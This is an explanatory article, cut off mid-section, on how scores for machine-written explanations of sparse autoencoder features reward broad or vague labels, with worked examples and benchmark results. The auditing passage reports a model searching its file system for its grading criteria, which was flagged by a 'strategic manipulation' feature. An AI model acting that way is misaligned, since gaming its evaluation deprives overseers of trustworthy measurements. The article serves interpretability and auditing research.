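# Scoring explanations of neural features so that vague ones are not rewarded

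## What is being scored, and what makes an explanation vague?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the inside of a neural network in plain language. One model is given texts that activate some small part of the network and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict whether the same part will activate on other texts, and the better the predictions, the higher the description's score. Researchers rely on these scores to decide which descriptions to believe, but several common scoring methods give high scores to descriptions so general that a reader learns little from them. How that happens depends on what exactly the descriptions are about and on the different ways they can be wrong.

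### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that it recomputes at every layer. A *feature* is any single number that the network computes from an input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an equally broad definition, any function of the input that returns one number. Examples include a neuron's output and a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs. The feature's value on an input is its *activation*, and the feature is *active* there (or "fires") when the activation is above some threshold, often zero.

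Single neurons make poor subjects for a short description, because many of them fire on inputs that have nothing obvious in common. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard attempt to get around this. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a few active features out of a large dictionary. In the version that Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, an encoder takes the list of numbers x and computes a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from h. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

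‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the copy is from the original. The term ‖h‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries of h, which penalises every active feature, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Either way, researchers hope that each feature in the dictionary will respond to one recognisable thing that a person could name in a few words.

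The dictionaries are far too large for anyone to read through. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presented machine-written explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 because manual inspection does not scale. Most of the explanations scored poorly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for every layer of seven models. The SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model have about 80,000 features at each of 64 layers, or some five million in all, and no more than 100 per layer are active on any one token. Someone who spent one minute on each feature would need nearly 30 years of eight-hour days.

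### The explainer and the scorer

So language models do the work, in two roles. The *explainer* receives examples of text on which the feature is active and writes an *explanation*, a short description of the inputs that activate it. The *scorer* receives the explanation and some texts, without the activations, and predicts where the feature is active. People can fill either role, but they are slow. In a July 2024 post, the open-source research group EleutherAI put the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with the model Llama 3.1 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

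Dugan and colleagues generate an explanation of a feature in one step and score it in another. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ten snippets of text with the active tokens in angle brackets and asked for a description of at most 20 words. They then gave the same model the description and 50 documents, and asked it to estimate how strongly the feature fires in each. The score was how well these estimates matched the real activations. Procedures differ in what they ask the scorer to predict and on which texts, and these choices matter a lot.

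*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats an explanation as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. It grades a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of examples that activate the feature. Support is stronger if the label predicts both when the feature is active and when it is inactive on unseen texts. The strongest support comes from tests with *hard negatives*, inputs that closely resemble activating ones but do not activate the feature, and from showing that the label fits the feature better than it fits similar ones.

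### Precision, recall and base rate

If the scorer only has to answer yes or no, an explanation works as a classifier. It sorts inputs into those it covers and those it does not. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, accordingly read an explanation as the claim that a neuron fires on all and only the inputs that the explanation picks out. Each half of that claim has its own measure:

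- *precision* = covered inputs on which the feature is active ÷ all covered inputs
- *recall* = active inputs that the explanation covers ÷ all active inputs

If an explanation is exactly right, the feature is active on all the inputs the explanation covers and only on those. Precision drops if the feature is inactive on some covered inputs, and recall drops if it is active on inputs the explanation doesn't cover. Precision should be compared with the *base rate*, which is the share of all inputs on which the feature is active. An explanation that covers every input has a precision equal to the base rate, and one that covers a random set of inputs has the same precision on average.

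Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate precision and recall with a toy neuron that fires on pets and a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "pet" scores 1 on both measures. "Animal" also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Both measures are needed to single out "pet" as the right explanation, because "animal" matches it on recall and "dog" matches it on precision.

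### The "stop" feature

Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and somebody checks it on 10,000 short windows of text. It is active in 100 of them, so the base rate is 1%. The table uses made-up numbers to compare four explanations of this feature and show the trade-offs.

| Explanation | Windows covered | Covered and active | Covered but inactive | Active but missed | Precision | Recall |
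|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Vacuous: English text | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 1% | 100% |

Even the specific explanation is slightly off, since a feature need not exactly match a phrase that a person would choose. The explanation covers ten windows with "won't stop" in which the feature does not fire. It also misses ten in which the feature fires on "stop" after some other word, perhaps "can't".

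The example comes from a real neuron. In the paper behind OpenAI's 2023 release, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. A year later, Gao and colleagues wrote that the neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score. EleutherAI then used the version with "don't" and "won't" to explain the two ways this kind of classifier can fail.

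### Four different faults

An explanation can have at least four separate faults, and people tend to call all of them vagueness. A score that detects one fault may miss another.

An explanation is *too broad* when it covers many inputs on which the feature is not active. "The word 'stop'" covers 400 windows, and the feature is inactive in 300 of them. The explanation is clear, since any two readers would agree on which windows contain the word. It also has some value, because its precision of 25% is 25 times the base rate. But it omits the condition that distinguishes this feature from others that respond to "stop".

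Gao and colleagues expect overly broad explanations to become a bigger problem as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. The "stop" example supports this expectation. A larger dictionary might contain a feature for "don't stop" alone, active in 50 windows. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would still have 100% recall for that feature, but its precision would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

The opposite mistake is an explanation that is *too narrow*. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is right about every window it covers but misses half of the active ones. EleutherAI found that some explanations were too narrow because the explainer had seen only examples of the feature's strongest activations. These explanations fitted the strong cases but not the rest of the feature's range. Explanations held up better when the examples were drawn evenly from the whole range.

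*Vague wording* is a fault of language, and it comes before any question of precision or recall. Huang and colleagues write that "the explanations often need their own explanations". One machine-written explanation they quote reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks are included. Another refers to pizza "and related food items", which could mean Italian food in general, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's 2023 collection contain the phrase "related to".

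Suppose the explainer had written "the word 'stop', specifically in negative phrases". If "specifically" narrows the claim, the explanation covers roughly the same 100 windows as the specific explanation and has a precision of about 90%. If it only adds an example, the explanation covers all 400 windows with "stop" and has a precision of 25%. The precision therefore depends on how a scorer reads the sentence, and a scorer may read it differently for different windows. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test sets, which is sensible if one wants clean error rates, but those rates then reflect little of the effect of vagueness.

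Some vagueness comes from the explainer's instructions. EleutherAI found that asking the explainer to reason step by step, or giving it extra information about a feature, tended to draw its attention to irrelevant details and produce vaguer explanations. Huang and colleagues go further and suggest writing explanations in a programming language or another formalism with fixed meanings. Gao and colleagues tried something similar because measuring precision for English explanations took too much compute. They used patterns of tokens with wildcards, which require no judgement to interpret. Exact explanations like these can still be wrong in other ways, and one of the patterns they show has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

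Finally, an explanation is *unfalsifiable* when no observed activation would count against it. For example, if the whole collection is in English, a tester who looks only at active windows will never find a counterexample to "English text". But on the all-and-only reading, "English text" implies that the feature fires in all 10,000 windows, and the feature is inactive in 9,900 of them. The explanation can therefore fail only if the test includes inactive windows and counts them.

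Some explanations can be made to fit any pattern of activations. If the label is "important words", a reader who already knows where the feature fired can call those words important and the others unimportant. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judge to be wary of such labels, including "things", "terms", "important words" and "context words". But a scorer who cannot see the activations has to guess which words count as important, and may guess wrong.

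### What depends on the labels

Explanation scores are also used to compare SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes SAEBench as the de facto standard suite for these comparisons. In one of its measures, a language model labels randomly chosen features, and a second model predicts from the labels whether each feature will fire. The comparisons that guide SAE design are often between SAEs that perform similarly. For one widely used SAE, Chanin found an average score of 0.839 on this measure and calculated that two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. A scoring rule that inflated the scores of broad labels by a few hundredths could therefore rank the worse SAE higher.

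For auditors, a vaguely worded label can do as much damage as a broad one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes using SAE features tied to worrying concepts to pick out training transcripts for review. A feature named "strategic manipulation" flagged an episode in which the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. But features also fired when the model was only reading about a concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, and Anthropic's pipeline had to filter those cases out. An auditor needs to know whether the model is manipulating somebody or reading about manipulation, and the name "strategic manipulation" doesn't distinguish the two.

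Dugan and colleagues use explanations of features to let people inspect a detector of AI-written text, such as one that might flag a student's essay. Their strictest detectors keep only features whose explanations score above 0.7. The score therefore determines which evidence the student or teacher sees, and if broad explanations score too high, some of that evidence will be misleading.

Researchers who study circuits, which are groups of features that carry out a computation together, rely on labels to know what each feature does. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled for one circuit project. The experts had given the label "plural nouns" to 101 of them, spread over 18 layers and two models. Their notes record differences that the label leaves out. For example, one feature fires in algebra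 contexts, and another fires mainly on objects in prepositional phrases. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much, but did not test any. A "plural nouns" feature in a circuit diagram built on these labels could be any of up to 101 features.

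## How do the scores in use work?

An explanation score depends on which texts are in the test, what the scorer must predict about each one, and which formula turns the answers into a number. For broad explanations, the choice of texts matters most, because a false positive can lower the score only if the test includes inputs on which the feature is inactive. Most procedures still explain the feature first and then make predictions from the explanation (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*), but they differ a great deal in how they carry out these steps.

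### Rating the top examples

In the simplest test, which involves no predictions, a researcher shows a person or a model the explanation and the few inputs that make the feature fire most strongly, then asks how well the explanation fits. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version for neurons in image models, in which researchers compare the machine-written explanation with annotators' descriptions of the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Kopf and colleagues object that these images come from the extreme end of the neuron's range and may not represent its overall behaviour.

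A separate problem is that raters who see only active inputs cannot find the false positives that an overly broad explanation produces. Their ratings therefore measure only recall, and only on the strongest activations. For the "stop" feature, the top windows would all contain "don't stop" or something close to it. The explanations "the word 'stop'" and "English text" would both fit every window, though a careful rater would mark down "English text" for being so vague.

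Researchers have used ratings like these to check automated scores. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), people rated 81 explanations against 700 texts on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, and only about 0.3 with two scores that need less compute. But the top grade makes sense only for a text on which the feature is active, so we can learn little from this agreement about whether a score penalises broad explanations.

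Raters can catch false positives if they also see ordinary inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) used 180 inputs per neuron, with three raters for each input, at about $2.20 per explanation. At that price, rating the millions of features in a large dictionary is too expensive.

### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023. The simulator receives the explanation and a text, without the activations, and predicts a value for every token on a scale of about ten levels up to the feature's maximum. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the actual values, taken over all tokens of all texts together. If a is a token's actual activation, s the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

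r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

The correlation, r, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that doubling every prediction, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves r unchanged. The simulator therefore has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their units.

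Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, criticize the scale because one extreme activation stretches it, so that clearly different activations end up on the same level. In their alternative, the scorer reads three texts, one each from the low, middle and high part of the feature's range, and ranks them. They tested it on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped high and middle activations. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features with the ranking score, for 67 with a score that uses fixed levels, and for at most 22 with any yes-or-no score.

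Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 70b. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the simulator predicts all tokens in one pass and $18,700 if it predicts them one at a time, while the yes-or-no methods described below would cost roughly $600 to $700. Researchers therefore tend to simulate only a few texts per feature.

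Simulation is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons that respond to several unrelated things, reports its results as activation correlation scores, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, count simulation among the field's main tools. They also tested its stability by drawing new random sets of activating examples for the same features and measuring what share of the variation in scores came from differences between features that persisted across draws. For simulation, the estimate was about zero on both models they tried. One feature's simulation score from a single draw is therefore mostly chance, though an average over many features may be informative.

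### Top texts mixed with random ones

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give two reasons why Bills and colleagues also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine the texts with the highest activations and a random sample. Any given feature is inactive on nearly all texts drawn at random from a large collection, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no short explanation fits its whole range. Top-and-random sampling became standard. Even in 2023, OpenAI described a score of 0.8 as meaning that the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", a narrower claim than accounting for its behaviour as a whole.

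The "stop" feature shows what the mixture does to a broad explanation. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the simulator gives one yes-or-no prediction per window, and that it applies each explanation perfectly. Call the number of windows that are covered and active TP, covered but inactive FP, active but missed FN, and neither covered nor active TN. The Pearson correlation then becomes

r = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

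Over all 10,000 windows, the specific explanation ("stop" after "don't" or "won't") has 90 true positives, 10 false positives, 10 misses and 9,890 true negatives. Its correlation is 890,000 ÷ 990,000, or 0.90. The broad explanation ("the word 'stop'") has 100 true positives, 300 false positives, no misses and 9,600 true negatives, so its correlation is 960,000 ÷ 1,949,769, or 0.49. At natural rates, the correlation correctly ranks the specific explanation well above the broad one.

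A sample of 200 windows could instead consist of the 100 active ones and 100 drawn at random from the whole collection. On average, the random half contains one active window, three windows with an irrelevant "stop", and 96 others. The specific explanation still misses a tenth of the active windows, and its correlation stays at 0.90. The broad one misses no active windows and has only three false positives, so its correlation rises to 0.97, higher than the specific one's. This happens because the sample contains every active window but only about one in a hundred of the windows that the broad explanation wrongly matches.

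Real simulations predict an activation for each token, which adds another way to score well without being specific. Chen splits the pooled correlation into a part that comes from differences between texts and a part that comes from differences between tokens within a text. For 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, Chen calculated the score of a predictor that gives every token in a text that text's true average activation. This predictor can't distinguish between tokens within a text, yet it scored 0.288 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. A vague explanation couldn't simply match that score, because no explanation supplies the true averages. But the neuron's average activation varies a lot between texts in a top-and-random sample, so an explanation that identifies only the right kind of text can earn a good part of the available correlation.

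### Gao and colleagues' diagnosis

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the 2023 score "disproportionately depends on recall". They also wrote that looking at activating examples can create an illusion of interpretability, because an overly broad explanation seems to fit them all.

To measure precision cheaply, they used the token patterns mentioned earlier, also called n-grams. An improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph produces them, working backwards from texts on which the feature fires:

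1. Cut tokens from the start of the text until only the shortest ending remains that still activates the feature at half its original strength or more.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard that matches anything.
3. Insert a padding token at the beginning to find out whether the feature depends on absolute position in the text.

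The procedure would cut "please" from "please don't stop", find that "don't" cannot be replaced, and keep the pattern "don't stop". A computer can search any amount of text for such a pattern with almost no computation, so precision is easy to measure. Gao and colleagues built the patterns for each feature from up to 16 activations and used another 16 to measure recall.

One of the features shown has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. This is the reverse of the "stop" problem, as expected from patterns that come from 16 examples and match little beyond the phrasings in them. The method also can't express an explanation like "text in a sarcastic tone", and it treats activity as all or nothing. Its results also depend on the base rate. Some of the SAEs had features that fired on a large share of all tokens, and these were trivial to explain because almost any pattern correctly predicts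 a feature that is nearly always on. The n-grams therefore give real precision figures, but for a simpler kind of explanation than the English sentences people want to use.

### Detection and fuzzing

In 2024, EleutherAI gave the scorer a simpler task. In *detection*, the scorer reads the explanation and five whole texts at a time, in random order, and predicts whether each text contains the feature (1) or not (0). The original version used 50 texts that activate the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts that don't. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each, with 32 tokens per text.

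In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees texts with some tokens enclosed in markers and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. The scorer must count an example as correct only if every marked token fits. EleutherAI made its wrong examples by taking activating texts and marking tokens on which the feature had not fired. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a fuzzing score called *eleuther_fuzz*, whose wrong examples are inactive texts with random tokens marked.

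Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation very different scores, and the difference is sometimes useful. Paulo and colleagues describe an explanation that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and added that the tone was often formal or descriptive. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A scorer shown "is" between markers can tell that it is a linking verb. But nearly every text contains such a verb, and the explanation is too vague about context for the scorer to tell which texts activate the feature.

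Both methods were in wide use in 2026. According to Chen, the benchmark suite SAEBench runs detection on windows of 21 tokens, and Neuronpedia's server still uses a version of EleutherAI's original code. Neuronpedia lists its settings as 100 active and 100 inactive texts, but the stored run Chen describes, for a GPT-2 feature, has 20 active and five inactive texts. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable of the four scores they compared, and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change they tried, including rewording the explanation.

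Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall because the test includes inactive texts, but it measures precision only within the test. In a balanced test, the broad "stop" explanation covers all 100 active windows and about three of the 100 inactive ones, so its precision is 97%, compared with 25% in the full collection. A smaller test can miss the problem altogether. With 20 random inactive windows, there is a 54% chance that none of them contains "stop".

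Fuzzing penalizes this explanation even less. An inactive window counts against it only if the window contains "stop" and the markers fall on that word and nothing else. If the wrong examples come from activating texts, the misplaced markers in "please don't stop" fall on "please" or "don't", and a scorer who expects "stop" correctly rejects them. The explanation therefore gets a nearly perfect score even though it ignores "don't".

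These tests catch some bad explanations. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer examples from one feature's whole range, it wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". This explanation scored 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance, while one written from the feature's top examples, about food and leftovers, scored 0.89. Random inactive texts are therefore enough to expose a description that fits almost any text. They are much less likely to expose one that covers four times as many inputs as it should, because the extra inputs are still rare. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts seldom contain the relevant word. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore cannot show whether the feature fires on the word in general or only in a certain context, which would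 take hard negatives to determine.

### Balanced accuracy and F1

The score for detection and fuzzing is usually *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of active texts that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects.

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP ÷ (TP + FN) + TN ÷ (TN + FP)]

A scorer who always says yes or always says no gets 0.5. Because each group has its own denominator, the result doesn't depend on the mix of active and inactive texts. The sampling problem remains, though, because the formula gives the two groups equal weight however rare active texts are. Even over all 10,000 windows, the specific explanation gets ½ × (0.90 + 0.999), or 0.95, while the broad one gets ½ × (1.00 + 0.970), or 0.985.

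This happens because there are 99 times as many inactive windows as active ones, so missing one active window lowers the score as much as 99 false positives do. The broad explanation covers ten active windows that the specific one misses, so it would take 990 extra false positives to make the two scores equal. The broad explanation would then cover 1,100 windows with a precision of 9%. For a feature active in 0.1% of windows, one missed active window would lower the score as much as 999 false positives.

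*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it gives every error the same weight:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The specific explanation has an F1 of 0.90 at natural rates, and the broad one has an F1 of 0.40. The table also includes the other two explanations from the example. The correlation is undefined for "English text" because its prediction never varies.

| Explanation | Recall | Correlation, all windows | Correlation, half active and half random | Balanced accuracy | F1, all windows |
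|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.40 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Vacuous: English text | 1.00 | none | none | 0.50 | 0.02 |

F1 ranks the specific explanation above the broad one here only because it is calculated on all 10,000 windows. On the half-active sample, the specific explanation scores 0.95 and the broad one 0.985, so switching from balanced accuracy to F1 doesn't help if the researcher keeps the old test set.

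Testing at natural rates requires many examples. For a feature active in 1% of windows, a scorer would have to read 10,000 windows to find 100 active ones, and many features are far rarer. Zhang and Wang consider a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens. A small random test set will probably contain no active examples, and in that case any explanation, right or wrong, will look perfect as long as the scorer always answers "does not fire".

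A cheaper way is to keep the balanced test and correct the result for the base rate. If b is the base rate and f the share of inactive windows that the explanation covers, then

precision = recall × b ÷ [recall × b + f × (1 − b)]

With the true f of about 3%, the formula gives the broad explanation its correct precision of 25%. But a test with 100 inactive windows estimates f from only about three false positives. If there happens to be one, the formula gives a precision of 50%, and if there are six, it gives 14%. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy, and only more or better chosen inactive windows can reduce that noise.

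### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also proposed two scores in which no model has to answer a question. *Surprisal* scoring uses a language model's ability to predict text. The model computes how probable a text x is after it has read the explanation z, and how probable it is after a dummy explanation z₀, "Various unrelated sentences":

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

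A good explanation should make active texts easier to predict and help less with inactive ones. *Embedding* scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the query and each text into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the two lists measures how closely the text matches the explanation. This is the cheapest method, at about $50 for 100,000 features.

Both produce a number for each text, and the score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. If the numbers are all 0 or 1, the AUC equals balanced accuracy. It therefore has the same weakness. All active windows contain "stop" and only 3% of the inactive ones do, so a method that only checked for the word would score 0.985.

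Neither embedding scores nor surprisal scores agree closely with simulation scores. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.28 for embedding scores and 0.15 for surprisal scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scores mainly for quick first checks and think their surprisal setup needs work. Van der Ben and colleagues did not include either score among the four they studied in 2026.

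### Scores that generate new inputs

Other scores reverse the procedure. A model reads the explanation and writes texts, or draws pictures, that should activate the feature. The researcher then runs the network on them and records the feature's activations. EleutherAI asked for ten texts per explanation and counted how many activated the feature. In SASC, a method for text features that Atkinson and Feucht describe, the score is the average activation on the generated texts minus the average on unrelated texts, measured in standard deviations.

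CoSy, the method of Kopf and colleagues, does this for image models. An image generator makes pictures from the explanation, and an ordinary collection of photographs serves as the control. One score is the AUC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a control picture does. The other is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images

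Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output neurons whose correct label is known, such as the neuron for "coffee mug". In ResNet18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98, and random labels averaged 0.47. *LINE* (2026), a method that explains vision neurons through repeated guesses, still uses CoSy as a benchmark.

Generated inputs test precision, which is whether the feature fires on what the explanation covers. Active inputs that the explanation leaves out never enter the test, unless they happen to be among the controls. The test is therefore biased towards explanations that are too narrow. Suppose a generator writes windows for each "stop" explanation in the same proportions as the real collection, and the controls are random windows, 1% of which are active. "'Stop' after 'don't'" produces only active windows and gets an AUC of 0.995. The specific explanation gets 0.945, because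 a tenth of its windows do not activate the feature, and the broad one gets 0.62. The MADs, in the same order, are 9.9, 8.9 and 2.4. The narrowest explanation scores highest on both measures, although it misses half of the feature's activity. The check with coffee mugs would not reveal this bias, because it compares correct labels only with random ones, not with labels that are correct but too narrow.

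Generation also does not reliably catch the broad explanation. The figure of 0.62 assumes that a model asked for texts with the word "stop" writes typical ones in typical proportions. The model might well write "don't stop" every time, because the phrase is familiar, and then every text would activate the feature. EleutherAI expected a similar problem, that its generator might write only sentences with "don't" and none with "won't".

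Since generated and natural inputs err in opposite directions, it makes sense to use both. *FADE* (2025) combines four measures and warns that relying on a single one, such as simulation, often gives a misleading picture. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which applies the same measures, explains how they work. For *clarity*, a model generates texts from the explanation, and the score compares the feature's activations on them with those on random texts. For *responsiveness* and *purity*, a model reads natural texts and rates each one 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matches the explanation. Purity is high if the texts rated 2 are also the ones on which the feature fires most strongly. (The fourth measure, faithfulness, involves changing the activations.)

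Purity can penalise broad explanations, because texts that match the explanation but don't activate the feature lower the score. The size of the penalty again depends on how many such texts are in the sample. Purity penalises vague explanations less, because the calculation excludes texts that the model rated 1, meaning it was unclear whether the explanation applied. For an explanation like "the word 'stop', specifically in negative phrases", a model could rate dozens of texts 1, and none of them would lower the score.

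## How strongly do the scores favour broad explanations?

The figures for the "stop" feature came from made-up counts, but Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring formulas on real networks, including those behind 19 earlier studies. They started from correct explanations, made them worse on purpose, and recorded whether the scores went down.

### Doubling and halving a correct explanation

In these tests an explanation is a list with a 1 for each input it covers and a 0 for each input it doesn't. The *extra labels test* keeps all the 1s and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability m ÷ (n − m), where n is the number of inputs and m is the number the correct explanation covers. This makes the correct explanation cover about twice as many inputs, so its recall stays at 1 but its precision drops to about 0.5. The *missing labels test* turns each 1 into a 0 with probability one half, so precision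 stays at 1 and recall drops to about 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted only falls of more than 0.001. A formula passed if, in both tests, its score fell for over 90% of real features and over 90% of simulated features that matched a concept exactly.

The real features came from eight settings, six of them in vision. Four used output or hidden neurons of image classifiers, and two used features for attributes of birds, such as wing colour. Hidden neurons have no predefined meaning, so the dataset label that overlapped most with the neuron's activity served as the correct explanation. The other two settings used the outputs of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens, where the correct explanation is the token itself. None of the settings used SAE features or explanations written by a language model.

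The table gives the share of real features for which the score fell, averaged over the eight settings.

| Formula | Fell after doubling | Fell after halving | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 98.7% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% | No |
| AUC | 59.2% | 95.0% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 60.3% | 87.8% | No |
| Precision | 99.8% | 45.7% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 99.3% | 59.8% | No |
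| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 99.5% | 95.6% | Yes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.9% | 99.4% | Yes |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for "covered" varies. Cosine similarity and IoU also passed. IoU divides the number of inputs that are both covered and active by the number that are covered, active or both.

Recall can't fall when an explanation covers more inputs, so its 0% is expected. The two correlation rows are more informative because they use the same formula on different samples. Correlation fell for nearly every feature when all inputs were used, but for 60% when half the sample was drawn from the strongest activations.

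That 60% average is inflated by two bird settings, at 93% and 94%. The other six settings are between 45% and 51%, and a share near one half can arise by chance. In the halving test, for example, removing labels at random lowers precision about as often as it raises it, so the expected change is zero, and precision fell for 46% of features. In most settings, then, top-and-random correlation showed little sign of responding to the doubling.

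### Why rare features cause the failures

Suppose an explanation is exactly right and the feature's base rate is b. After doubling, the explanation wrongly covers a further share b of all inputs, out of the share 1 − b on which the feature is inactive. Balanced accuracy gives the inactive inputs half the weight, so it falls by

b ÷ [2 × (1 − b)]

This is close to b/2 for a rare feature, so it shrinks towards zero as the feature gets rarer. F1, by contrast, ignores inputs that are neither covered nor active. With as many false positives as true positives and no misses, it falls from 1 to 2/3 at any base rate.

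Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. The table shows the average fall in score after doubling a perfect explanation. (They rescaled correlation from its usual range of −1 to 1, which halves its falls.)

| Formula | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
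| Correlation, all inputs | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

Top-and-random correlation can stay the same after the doubling because the sample is small. The test used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, and the doubling can lower the score only if at least one of the random inputs is among those wrongly added. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − b)²⁵, where b is the base rate, which gives 93% for a base rate of 10%, 22% for 1% and 2.5% for 0.1%. In the simulations, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of runs.

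The results for real features fit this account. Each bird attribute appears in at least 5% of the images, and doubling lowered balanced accuracy for all of them, but it did so for fewer than 10% of the GPT-2 outputs. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so they are in the range where balanced accuracy is least sensitive to doubling.

The exact percentages depend on the cut-off of 0.001. For an ideal feature, balanced accuracy can fall by more than that only if the base rate is above 0.2%. In one image classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues found that balanced accuracy fell by more than the cut-off for 23% of neurons. That share was 4% with a cut-off of 0.01 and almost 100% with a cut-off of 0.0001. To avoid this problem, they suggest a stricter criterion, which requires the fall to stay above some fixed amount however rare the feature is. F1 meets this criterion, but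 balanced accuracy fails it no matter what amount is chosen.

A fall of 0.005 is also easy to miss in practice. If every feature in an SAE had a base rate of 1%, and every label went from exactly right to twice as broad as it should be, average balanced accuracy would fall by less than a third of the 0.016 that Chanin considered a meaningful difference between two runs.

### Real superclasses

Random doubling adds unrelated inputs, but people who describe a feature too broadly usually add related ones, such as all dogs for a neuron that fires on a single breed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. Instead of adding random inputs, they broadened each concept to its smallest superclass in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from specific to general.

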